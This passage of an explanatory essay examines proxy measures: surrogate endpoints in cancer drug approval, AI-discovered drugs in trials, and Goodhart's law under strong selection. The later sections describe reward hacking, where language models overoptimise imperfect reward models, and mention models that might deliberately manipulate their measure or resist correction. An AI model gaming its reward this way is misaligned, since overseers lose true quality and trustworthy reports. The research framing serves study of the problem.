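The fourth is the most demanding. It requires every path in the diagram from the treatment to the good to run through the proxy. The CAST drugs could not have met it, because flecainide put patients at a risk that the number of extra heartbeats did not measure.

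Researchers have found the criteria hard to use. The second requires a trial that has already measured the true outcome, which is the work that a surrogate is supposed to save. The fourth requires them to show that there is no difference, and a small trial may find none because it is small. They also cannot assign patients at random to have large or small tumours, so patients with the same surrogate result on different treatments may differ in other ways. And even if a surrogate meets the criteria for one drug, the next drug may have different side effects.

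### Patients who respond and drugs that work

Patients whose tumours shrink usually live longer. Doctors often cite this link to defend tumour shrinkage as a proxy, but the link alone is not enough to justify it.

Suppose a trial has 100 patients on an old drug and 100 on a new one. In each group, half have a slow cancer and will live 24 months, and half have a fast one and will live 12. Neither drug changes how long they live. The old drug shrinks tumours in 20 of the slow cases and 5 of the fast ones, and the new drug shrinks them in 40 of the slow cases and 10 of the fast ones.

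| | Old drug | New drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose tumours shrink | 25 | 50 |
| Their average survival | 21.6 months | 21.6 months |
| Average survival of the other patients | 16.8 months | 14.4 months |
| Average survival of the whole group | 18 months | 18 months |

On either drug, patients whose tumours shrink live several months longer than those whose tumours do not. The new drug doubles the number of patients whose tumours shrink, but it does not extend anyone's life, because shrinkage is only a sign that the disease was slower to begin with.

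Researchers have to compare whole trials to find out whether a drug with a larger effect on the proxy also has a larger effect on survival. Each trial is one point on a graph, with the treatment's effect on the proxy along one axis and its effect on survival along the other. If the points lie close to a line, larger effects on the proxy have reliably gone with larger effects on survival. The correlation coefficient R measures how closely the points fit the line, with 1 meaning a perfect fit.

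Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses treatments for the public health system, considers a surrogate highly reliable if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for R is at least 0.85, and invalid if the upper end is 0.70 or less (van de Weerdt, Duits and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*). R squared is the share of the variation in survival effects between trials that the effect on the surrogate accounts for, which is about 72% at an R of 0.85 and 49% at 0.70.

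Many surrogates fall in between, and for these the question remains open. IQWiG may then ask how large an effect on the surrogate would have to be to predict at least some effect on survival, and accept the surrogate only when a drug's effect on it exceeds that threshold.

The rule is much stricter than it looks because it applies to the ends of the interval rather than to R itself. By a common approximation that treats all trials as equally precise, bringing the lower end up to 0.85 would take about 15 trials if the observed R were 0.95 and about 85 if it were 0.90. Few diseases have had that many comparable trials, so even a good surrogate may fail to qualify for lack of evidence.

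A surrogate that is reliable for one disease may not be for another. *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs* (Jamal, Sahvan and colleagues, 2025) lists two uses that specialists generally accept: progression-free survival in neuroendocrine tumours, and three years without a relapse after surgery for colon cancer. Even the first is not entirely reliable. In three trials in neuroendocrine tumours, the drug everolimus lengthened progression-free survival without a demonstrated gain in survival. One possible reason is that 35% of patients on everolimus stopped being counted before their cancer progressed, compared with 20% of the comparison group. If side effects drove out patients who were about to get worse, the drug would look better than it was among those who remained.

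Most planners outside medicine will never have 15 comparable trials. They can still avoid the error shown in the table above by asking whether programmes that raised the measure more did more good, rather than whether people with high scores were better off. The same question applies to ageing clocks, which estimate how fast a body is ageing.

### What became of 392 cancer approvals

Regulators constantly use surrogates in cancer medicine, though few of these have passed a test like IQWiG's. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* (Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad, 2024) followed 392 cancer drug approvals that the FDA granted between September 2006 and January 2023. Each approval covers one use of a drug, so the same drug can appear more than once.

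| Outcome | Approvals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FDA approved the drug because patients lived longer | 87 | 22% |
| Approved on a surrogate; a later test showed a survival gain | 38 | 10% |
| Approved on a surrogate; later tests showed no survival gain | 109 | 28% |
| No randomised survival results yet | 130 | 33% |
| Withdrawn | 28 | 7% |

Researchers had later tested 147 of the surrogate-based approvals for survival, and 38 of them, about a quarter, showed a gain. Together with the 87 approvals that rested on survival from the start, this makes 125 of the 392, or 32%, that have shown a survival gain at some point. (One sentence in the paper gives 153 tested and 29 with a gain, but its abstract, its table of outcomes and its total of 125 all agree with the figures here.)

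Some of the other two thirds of cancer drugs may also extend life. For 130 approvals nobody knows whether they do, and some of the 109 that showed no gain probably do help. Across the later tests the median hazard ratio was 0.78, and three quarters of the estimates were 0.89 or lower. Only about a quarter of the tests were statistically significant, so many of the rest must have pointed towards longer survival without proving it. However, Elbaz and colleagues counted a drug as a success if any trial was positive, even when others were not, so the count of 38 may be too high.

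*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers a narrower group of 102 cancer drug uses that the FDA first approved early on a proxy and later approved fully. In the trials meant to confirm the benefit, 34 of the 102 (33%) showed a survival gain. Only 35 trials reported quality-of-life results, and 14 of those showed an improvement.

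These figures cover only the successes and leave out another 30 uses that companies or the FDA had withdrawn. If none of those extended life, including them would lower the share with a survival gain from 33% to 26%, close to the quarter that Elbaz and colleagues found.

Neither study measures how well the surrogates track survival in IQWiG's sense, since each just counts the drugs that passed and failed. But when the FDA approves a cancer drug because it shrank tumours or delayed their growth, a planner should not assume that patients will live longer, since researchers have demonstrated a survival gain in roughly one in four of the cases they have checked.

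### The case for approving on a proxy

Patients with a fatal disease may not have time to wait for survival results. Tibau and colleagues cite an estimate that early approval has brought important drugs to patients about three years sooner. Someone with a year to live could reasonably choose a drug with a one-in-four chance of a proven benefit, if the side effects were bearable and there was no better option. But the amount of time surrogates save is disputed, and van de Weerdt and colleagues cite an analysis that found it fairly small.

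Defenders also argue that survival results can make a good drug look useless. Suppose a drug adds six months of life whether patients take it early or late. If everybody in the comparison group switches to it when their cancer grows, both groups gain about six months and the trial shows no difference. This is because the trial has compared taking the drug early with taking it late, rather than with not taking it at all.

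This objection is sound, but the error can also go the other way. Once researchers know that a drug extends life in late disease, a trial of earlier use ought to offer it to the comparison group when their cancer grows. Van de Weerdt and colleagues found that this often did not happen in trials of newer hormone drugs for prostate cancer. In the trials that gave abiraterone before or alongside chemotherapy, between 42% and 78% of comparison patients who went on to further treatment never received abiraterone, though some received a similar drug. Those trials probably exaggerate how much patients gain by starting the drug early.

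The solution is to decide beforehand which question the trial should answer. For a new drug, researchers need to know whether patients who get it live longer than patients who never do. For an established drug that doctors want to use sooner, researchers need to compare starting it now with starting it later, and every patient in the trial should eventually get it.

Another defence, which some of the FDA's advisers made for Avastin, is that survival is not the only thing that matters. A patient may be glad of several months without pain or worry even if they die no later. If that is the goal, researchers can ask patients about it, and the answers so far are not very encouraging. Jamal and colleagues examined 67 trials behind 60 approvals for cancers of the digestive system. Of the 28 trials that relied on a surrogate, 21 measured quality of life and only 5 found an improvement. Elbaz and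 colleagues cite earlier research showing that few cancer drugs improve quality of life without also extending life.

Trials that measure survival do not always find a large benefit either. In the 39 digestive cancer trials where survival was a main endpoint, the median gain was 2.1 months, and only 12 reported better quality of life. Patients can learn from a survival result that the benefit is real, but they still have to judge whether two more months are worth the treatment.

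### Accelerated approval and the duty to confirm

The United States has tried to use proxies to approve drugs sooner without relying on them permanently. In 1992, partly in response to patient groups, the FDA created accelerated approval. A company can sell a drug for a serious disease once it has shown an effect on a surrogate that the FDA considers "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must also run confirmatory trials. If they succeed, the FDA grants full approval. If they fail, it can remove that use from the drug's label, as it did with Avastin.

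The arrangement depends on the later trials taking place. Tibau and colleagues found that 21 of the 102 confirmatory trials had not started when the FDA granted early approval. The drugs awaiting those trials took a median of 5.6 years to reach full approval, twice as long as drugs whose trials were already running. Drugs that turned out to extend life reached full approval in 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 years for those that did not, so a long delay is weak evidence that a drug does not extend life.

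A December 2022 law gave the FDA the power to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before approval. The agency used this power in 2024 when, Zettler reports, it declined to approve the lymphoma drug odronextamab because patients had not begun to enrol in the confirmatory parts of the trials.

Two weaknesses remain. The FDA sometimes accepts one surrogate as confirmation of another, so a company can win early approval because tumours shrank and full approval because they took longer to grow. The duty to confirm also does not cover every drug approved on a surrogate. Elbaz and colleagues counted 305 such approvals, of which only 115 were accelerated. The other 190 were regular approvals, with no similar duty to find out whether patients benefit.

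Planners in other fields can use the same basic bargain, for example by releasing money in stages. It works best if they pay for the confirming study and start it before the early results arrive, because afterwards the people running the programme have little reason to hurry.

### AI-discovered drugs in trials

Companies now use AI to choose a drug's target (the protein it should act on), to design the molecule, or both. Their drugs then go through the same human trials as any others. In phase 1, researchers test whether a small group of people can take the drug safely and measure how their bodies absorb it. In phase 2, they look for signs that it works in patients, and in phase 3 they try to confirm this in a much larger group.

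The most widely quoted figures come from Jayatunga and colleagues, who in 2024 reviewed 75 AI-discovered drugs and vaccines that had entered human trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the counts behind their percentages. In phase 1, 21 of 24 succeeded (nearly 90%), compared with about half of all drugs historically (estimates range from 40% to 65%). In phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded (40%), which is about the usual rate.

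Ten drugs is a small sample, so a result of 4 out of 10 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 74%. The phase 1 figure is more precise, with a range of 68% to 97%.

Newer figures support the same conclusion. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compares small drug companies that use AI with similar companies that do not. Over the most recent three years, 75% of the AI programmes passed phase 1, well above their peers, and the two groups did about equally well in phase 2. Too few had reached the end of phase 3 to analyse. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) reports a larger count, presented at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, in which 117 AI-enabled treatments from 63 companies had entered human trials and 60 had completed phase 1. This count measures how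 many drugs are in development but not how good they are, because a drug can complete a trial without succeeding in it.

The success rates fit what each phase tests. A molecule's safety and its ability to reach the right part of the body depend largely on its chemistry, as *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains, and AI seems to be good at chemistry. Whether blocking a certain protein will help a patient depends on the biology of the disease, which researchers often understand poorly.

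*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports a less flattering explanation of the phase 1 results from Bender and colleagues, who object that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. Roland confirms part of this, reporting that the largest share of the programmes in the IQVIA comparison used AI to design molecules, typically for known targets. A fair comparison would match each AI drug with an ordinary drug aimed at an equally familiar target, but IQVIA matched companies by type and size.

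### What happens to 100 candidates

Suppose the figures are right and 100 candidates enter phase 1. Assume a phase 1 pass rate of 85% for AI-discovered drugs and 50% for other drugs, and a phase 2 pass rate of 40% for both. Santoro (2026) puts the average cost of a trial at about $4 million in phase 1 and $13 million in phase 2, so the cost of each success can also be estimated.

| Per 100 candidates | AI-discovered | Historical |
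|---|---|---|
| Pass phase 1 | 85 | 50 |
| Pass phase 1 but fail phase 2 | 51 | 30 |
| Pass both | 34 | 20 |
| Trial cost for each candidate that passes both | $44 million | $53 million |

AI-discovered candidates pass both phases 70% more often. The gain is real, because the phase 2 success rate would have dropped if AI had merely helped poor drugs through phase 1. But the whole gain comes from phase 1, and a candidate that reaches phase 2 is no more likely to work because AI discovered it. The cost of each success falls by only about a sixth, because companies pay for more phase 2 trials and most of those still fail. With IQVIA's 75% for phase 1, the number passing both phases would be 30 instead of 34.

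The uncertainty in the phase 2 rate matters more. If that rate were 12%, about 10 of the 100 would pass both phases, fewer than the historical 20. If it were 74%, about 63 would.

A company's phase 1 success rate is therefore a poor proxy for its ability to cure disease, because it measures how well the company makes safe molecules. Passing phase 2 is better evidence, but many phase 2 trials also rely on surrogates, so some of the 34 may turn out like Avastin. According to Santoro, Boston Consulting Group assumed ordinary success in phase 3 and estimated that an AI-discovered drug's overall chance of reaching the market had risen from 5–10% to 9–18%.

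### Rentosertib and zasocitinib

Two drugs from late-stage trials show why the choice of measure matters as much as the success rate.

Insilico Medicine used AI to pick the target of rentosertib and to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and is usually fatal. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the phase 2a trial, in which researchers in China assigned 71 adults to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. They measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. McTiernan (2026) reports in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* that forced vital capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo.

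With about 18 patients in each group, these averages are uncertain. The confidence interval for the placebo group ran from a loss of 116 millilitres to a gain of 76. The researchers designed the trial mainly to test safety, and they called the quality-of-life results "largely inconclusive", although coughing improved at the highest dose (AJMC, *AI Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*). When a company picks the best-performing dose from a small trial, that dose's true effect is likely to be smaller than the one measured.

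Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had treated the first patient in a phase 3 trial of rentosertib. The company plans to follow 320 patients at 47 centres in China for a year, which should show whether the effect on the lungs lasts, but the main endpoint is still the yearly decline in lung capacity. Regulators accept that measure for this disease, and the FDA approved a rival drug in October 2025 after a trial of similar design. Lung capacity clearly matters to patients, since they need their lungs to stay alive. But no approved drug for the disease acts on the same target as rentosertib, so the results of earlier drugs are a weaker guide to whether saving lung capacity in this way will save lives. Researchers will also record the time until each patient's disease first worsens, and a planner should look at that result, and at deaths, before calling the drug a success.

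Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is an easier case. Nimbus Therapeutics developed it with the software company Schrödinger, using physics simulations and machine learning, and Takeda later bought it. In a phase 3 trial, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% on an older pill, deucravacitinib (Stein Gold (2026), in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*). Clear skin is close to being the good itself, and patients can see it within weeks, so there is little need to infer a benefit from something else. Skin clearance would not reveal side effects, so researchers still have to watch for them over years of use.

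The result is good evidence of a better molecule but weak evidence that AI can find new ways to treat disease, because both pills block the same protein, TYK2, and deucravacitinib had been on the market since 2022. Rentosertib is the more important test of whether AI can choose a target, but the evidence that it helps patients is much weaker.

Other programmes have already failed. Recursion, one of the best-known AI drug companies, dropped its lead AI-discovered drug in 2025 when early signs of benefit did not last. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug did not get past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Failures like these are common with ordinary drugs too.

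Santoro wrote in July 2026 that AI had not yet produced an approved medicine. The claim depends partly on definitions, because FDA records do not show whether a company used AI to discover a drug. The FDA is due to decide on zasocitinib in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). If the FDA approves it, people who count Schrödinger's mix of simulation and machine learning as AI could call zasocitinib the first AI-discovered medicine on the US market. Others would still be waiting for a drug like rentosertib.

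## Deciding how hard to pursue a measure

A measure can pass the tests in the previous section and still fail when people select strongly for high scores. The evidence that it tracks the good comes from ordinary options, such as drugs and projects that people have already tried, but the option with the highest score is unusual. Its score may be high because it is very good, because the measurement erred in its favour, or because somebody found a way to raise the score without making the option better. The harder people select for the score, the more often they choose an option that scores well because of error or gaming.

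### Four ways a measure fails under pressure

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms, and a government programme to generate electricity from wind could run into all of them.

Suppose a ministry measures the wind at 500 sites for a year and builds turbines at the ten windiest. Some of these sites will have had an unusually windy year, so on average the ten will produce less power than the readings suggested. This is regressional failure, and it affects every imperfect measure because selecting high scores also favors scores that were raised by luck.

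In extremal failure, the options with the highest scores lie outside the range where people learned how the measure relates to the good. Near the ground, wind speed rises with height, so height is a reasonable proxy for wind speed. But the relationship changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the air that the ground directly affects, so a company flying turbines on very long cables could not rely on it.

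Causal failure happens when acting on a measure changes whatever connected it to the good. Turbines take energy from the wind, so if a ministry crowds them into one windy area, they can slow the wind so much that the original readings no longer apply. The heart drugs in the CAST trial are another example, since they suppressed extra heartbeats without repairing the damaged muscle.

Adversarial failure occurs only when other people have aims of their own. If the ministry pays developers for every megawatt of capacity they install, some will put large generators where there is little wind. Manheim and Garrabrant call such cases cobra effects, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred the snakes to collect the money.

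Regressional failure is the mildest of the four. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* questions whether it belongs under Goodhart's law. The doubt is reasonable, because luck alone can make results fall short of their scores without making the measure useless. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind to beat, since people can use statistics to estimate how much of a high score is luck. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because the change can be sudden and ordinary data may show no sign of it.

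### The best of 1,000 projects

It is possible to calculate how much harm luck does. Suppose an agency scores 1,000 research projects and funds the one with the highest score. Each score M is the project's true value G plus an independent error X:

M = G + X

Suppose G and X are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so that the score M contains as much noise as information. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of M is √2, so the winning project has an expected score of 3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.58.

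Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for the next step. When the averages are 0, a project with score m has an expected true value of

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) ÷ (Var(G) + Var(X))

With equal variances this is half the score, or 2.29. An agency that could see G directly would have got 3.24, and one that chose at random would have got 0. The agency therefore got about 70% of the possible gain by using a very noisy measure.

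| Projects scored | Expected value of the winner | If the agency could see true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

Selecting from more projects always helps here, but each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. Improving the score often takes less work. If two independent reviewers score each of the 1,000 projects and the agency averages their scores, the winner's expected value rises to 2.65. That is almost as good as scoring 10,000 projects once each, and it takes 2,000 reviews instead of 10,000.

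Halving every score does not change which project wins, but the agency should still halve the winning score before it promises anyone results. If some scores are noisier than others, the agency should shrink the noisier ones more, and a different project may then come first.

### When errors can be enormous

The calculation depends on the errors being normally distributed, which makes large ones extremely rare. Under this distribution, an error of more than six standard deviations is about 1.4 million times rarer than one of more than three. Errors from a misplaced decimal point, a software bug or a fraudulent result don't follow this pattern, and can put a score off by a factor of ten or a thousand. A distribution is called heavy-tailed if the chance of a large value falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

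Suppose that true value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the error is always at least 0.1, with

P(X > x) = (0.1 ÷ x)³

An error twice as large is then only eight times rarer. Across all projects, the measure looks excellent, with a correlation of 0.96 between score and true value. The agency sets a minimum score and picks at random among the projects that reach it.

| Minimum score | Share of projects that reach it | Their average true value |
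|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 20 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1 in 2,700 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1 in 850,000 | 0.53 |

For any minimum m of 1.1 or more, the average is m ÷ (2m − 1), which falls towards 0.5 as m rises. To reach a score of 2, a perfect project needs an error of 1 and a worthless one needs an error of 2, which is eight times rarer, so a score of 2 is still some evidence of quality. To reach 10, they need errors of 9 and 10, and the larger error is only 1.4 times rarer. At that level, nearly every project qualifies because of an error that could have happened to any of them.

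*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) prove general versions of this result. In every row of the table below, the error is independent of the good, and people accept options that score above a rising threshold.

| The good, G | The error, X | Result | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite average and no upper limit | P(X > t + 1) ÷ P(X > t) tends to 0 | Expected G grows without limit | Kwa and colleagues |
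| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Expected G rises and then stays level | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Finite average; for some p > 1, t^p × P(G > t) ÷ P(X > t) tends to 0 | Subexponential | Expected G returns to the average for all options | Kwa and colleagues |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law, density proportional to 1/x^β, with β > 3 and β ≠ 4 | G and M become negatively correlated among the top scorers | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
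| Power law, density proportional to 1/g^γ, with γ > 3 | Power law with β > 3 | Among the top scorers, the correlation tends to 1 if γ < β and turns negative if γ > β (leaving out γ − β = 2) | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |

Normal errors meet the condition in the first row. "Subexponential" is slightly stricter than heavy-tailed. It means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. The worked example uses β = 4, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang exclude for technical reasons, but β = 4 behaves the same way as nearby values.

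El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a negative correlation among the top scorers the "strong" Goodhart's law. The correlation arises because a bad option needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and when errors follow a power law, larger ones tend to overshoot the threshold by more. The worst of the accepted options therefore tend to have the highest scores. The result is less alarming than the term suggests, at least when G has an upper limit and the error is independent, because expected G falls from its peak only to the average for all options. The agency has wasted its effort and lost the gain that milder selection would have brought, but on average it has done no worse than if it had chosen at random.

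They also offer a rough limit on how selective to be when errors follow a power law. The share of options accepted should be no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between the measure and the good. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about the top half, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. This limit is too cautious in many cases. In the worked example, it would stop the agency at the top 30%, although the average keeps improving until about the top 8%. When the good also follows a power law, selection can be much stricter before trouble starts. In one of their calculations, trouble began only at around the top one in four million.

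### When bad options get the largest errors

Selecting by a measure can do worse than a lottery when the measure's error depends on the good. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that expected G can then fall without limit as the selection threshold rises. In their example, G is never above 0, and −G follows an exponential distribution. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of G, so routine checks of bias and spread would not reveal the problem. But the error follows a power law with exponent 4 + 1/(1 − G), which makes huge errors more common for worse options, so a high enough threshold selects mostly terrible ones.

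Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, use "strong" for a more severe outcome, in which expected G falls to its minimum. They find this when G is exponential and the error follows a power law and tends to be larger when G is smaller. In their example, thinner tails make the good disappear faster, so a planner cannot rely on tail thickness alone. They also prove that if G and X are jointly normal and G varies more than X, expected G keeps growing with the threshold, however the two are correlated.

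The harm does not require heavy tails. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, shows this with an example of a language model that can answer a question in only three ways. Each answer's score is 0.6 times its true quality plus 0.4 times a spurious feature, such as a confident tone.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Spurious feature | Score |
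|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before any optimisation, average quality is 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.743. The score is positively correlated with quality and correctly ranks A above B, the two answers that make up 98% of the output. But C has the highest score, so a system that always gives the highest-scoring answer always gives C, and average quality drops to 0.4.

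Moderate pressure works well. If the model writes four answers and a program keeps the highest-scoring one, average quality is about 0.84, because the four usually include an A and seldom include a C. With 20 answers, a C turns up a third of the time and average quality falls to 0.73, slightly worse than with no selection. With 100 answers, it falls to 0.47. Someone who tested the score only by picking the best of four answers would reasonably expect picking from more to improve quality further.

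El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a less artificial case, a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever they have been shown. The designers' measure underestimated this shift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure correlated at 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. The algorithm that did best on the measure scored 61,099 on it but only 986 on true satisfaction, for which the best available score was 56,539.

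### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, made the first careful measurements of this pattern in language models. Developers often tune a language model with a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements the researchers needed, so they used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of people and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised language models against these imperfect copies while tracking the gold score.

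They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself so that it scores higher. They measured the distance d from the original model as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The gain in gold score, R, followed these curves:

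- best-of-n: R = d(α − β_d), where β_d = βd
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's flaws reduce the gain. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), half the distance at which its gain falls back to zero. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at about 37% of the distance at which its own gain falls back to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

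Larger reward models and more data reduced the damage. Luck alone could not have caused the fall, since with normal errors the gold score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues mainly blamed extremal failure, because the tuned models produced answers unlike any the reward model had learned from. They also tried a common safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original model, but it had the same effect as stopping early and gave no better gold score at a given distance from that model.

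Later work has supported the shape of the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that tune a model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for the length of answers, an obvious spurious feature, did not remove the problem and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of later research, gives much the same explanation as Gao and colleagues, that strong optimisation moves a model into regions where its evaluator has seen few examples.

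Kwa and colleagues weakened the case for the penalty. They proved that if the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can earn an unlimited average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original, by very rarely producing an answer with an enormous score. But in the two open reward models they tested, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. If other reward models are similar, heavy tails are probably not why the gold score fell, and a link between error and quality, as in Gans's example, is a more likely cause. Kwa and colleagues accept that error and quality are probably not independent in practice.

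The exact constants matter little now, since they come from GPT-3-generation models and a simulated judge. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might stop holding once models were capable enough to manipulate the measure deliberately.

### The case for pushing hard anyway

Crude measures have often served people well. For decades, chip makers fitted more transistors onto each chip and plant breeders raised wheat yields. Neither number is what people ultimately want, but both efforts brought enormous gains. A planner who had stopped early for fear of Goodhart's law would have given up most of those gains.

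The mathematics partly explains why. If errors are normally distributed, the expected value of the top-scoring option is the expected value of the option a perfect measure would pick, multiplied by the correlation between the measure and the good. An agency that picks the top scorer from 1,000 projects, using a measure with a correlation of 0.3, can expect a project 0.97 standard deviations above average. With a perfect measure that it could afford to use on only three projects, it could expect 0.85. A cheap, weak measure can therefore be the better choice because people can apply it to many more options.

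These successes are a biased sample, since people remember the measures that worked. Customers could also quickly check for themselves whether a new computer was faster or whether there was more bread. A programme to slow ageing has no such check for decades.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, take the opposite view of general-purpose AI. They argue that nobody can write down everything people want from such a system, so nobody can know the tails of the error. They conclude that strong Goodhart is a plausible default, and that developers should limit optimisation and leave a safety margin because they cannot locate the breaking point beforehand. Their claim that the tails are unknown is convincing, but it is not evidence that the tails are heavy. The harm a mistake could do is a better argument for a margin. An agency that funds a few bad projects can learn from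 them and select less strictly next year, but developers may have no second chance with a system that people cannot correct or switch off, which is the case that worries Maier and colleagues.

### Choosing how far to go

Stopping early is the natural choice when people can check the good itself, slowly, on a sample. The check has to be separate from the score. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, describes AI systems that run research on their own and stop when the score stalls or the budget runs out. Neither condition would detect that true quality had started to fall while the score was still rising. A better rule has four steps:

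1. Set aside a slower and more accurate test of the good, and never use it to select individual options.
2. Increase the pressure in stages, for example from the best of 4 to the best of 16 and then the best of 64.
3. At each stage, run the slower test on a random sample of the options selected.
4. When the average result stops improving, return to the stage before.

In Gans's example, this rule would detect the fall from 0.84 at four answers to 0.76 at 16. Researchers need about 400 results at each stage to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of a fifth of a standard deviation. A programme that will make only one choice cannot collect these results, so it has to choose its margin by judgement.

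If nobody can check the good itself in time, planners can choose at random among the options with good scores. AI researchers call this quantilising. It limits the damage whatever the errors in the scores look like. If one ordinary option in 1,000 is disastrous, at most one in 100 of the top-scoring tenth can be, because the top tenth cannot contain more disasters than the whole. In Gans's example, a random choice from the top-scoring half of the answers gives an average quality of 0.88, which is better than taking the top-scoring answer from any number of them. But when the measure is sound, quantilising gives a smaller gain. With normal errors, an agency that picks at random from the top ten of 1,000 projects can expect a gain of about 1.9 standard deviations, instead of 2.3 from picking the top-scoring project.

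Combining several measures helps when their errors have different causes. An average works well against ordinary noise, as with the two reviewers, but one enormous error can dominate it, so the median is safer. Suppose each of three measures goes wildly wrong for one project in 100, independently of the others. The average will be wrong for about three projects in 100, and the median for about three in 10,000. Neither helps if the measures share a flaw, as three reward models might if they learned from the same people's preferences.

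Improving the measure is usually the best answer to extremal and causal failure, because these failures come from what the measure leaves out or from data that no longer apply. The wind ministry could build a few turbines, measure the wind again, and then choose the next sites. Gao and colleagues estimated the effect of the same approach on language models. If developers divide a training run of total distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh judgements before each one, the final gold score rises by βd log k, assuming α and β stay the same throughout. The new data would not reduce the part of the loss that comes from luck.

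Planners have good reason to pursue a measure hard when its errors are thin-tailed and unrelated to quality. They can look for evidence in past errors. If the largest error in 1,000 checks is three or four times the typical one, the errors may well be normally distributed, but an error 50 times the typical size is a clear warning that they are not. Even so, 1,000 checks reveal little about errors that occur once in a million options, so they only support selection about as strict as picking the best of 1,000.

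Hard selection can also make sense when errors are large, if the good varies even more. The last row of the table of theorems, where γ is less than β, covers this case, and a very high score then usually means a very good option. Amodei's claim that a few discoveries account for most of the progress in biology suggests that research may be like this. If he is right, an agency looking for such discoveries should select harder than one choosing among similar projects, as long as a worthless or harmful project could not easily earn the same score.

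## Training AI without rewarding the means as the end

Developers who train an AI system by reinforcement learning need a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does. If the rule rewards only reaching the goal, the system may succeed too rarely to learn anything, so developers often add smaller rewards for useful steps towards it. This can turn a means into an end, because the system may repeat a rewarded step forever and never reach the goal.

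### Reward and value

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the distinction between ends and means. The reward of a state, or situation, is how good it is now. Its value is that reward plus how good the states that follow are likely to be if the system acts as well as it can from then on. A visit to the dentist has a low reward and a high value, while an evening of heavy drinking is often the reverse.

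If the reward function is right, a state's reward corresponds to its final value, and the rest of its value is instrumental. For a system that runs indefinitely, the value of a state s is

V(s) = the expected sum of (r − r\*) over all the steps from s onwards

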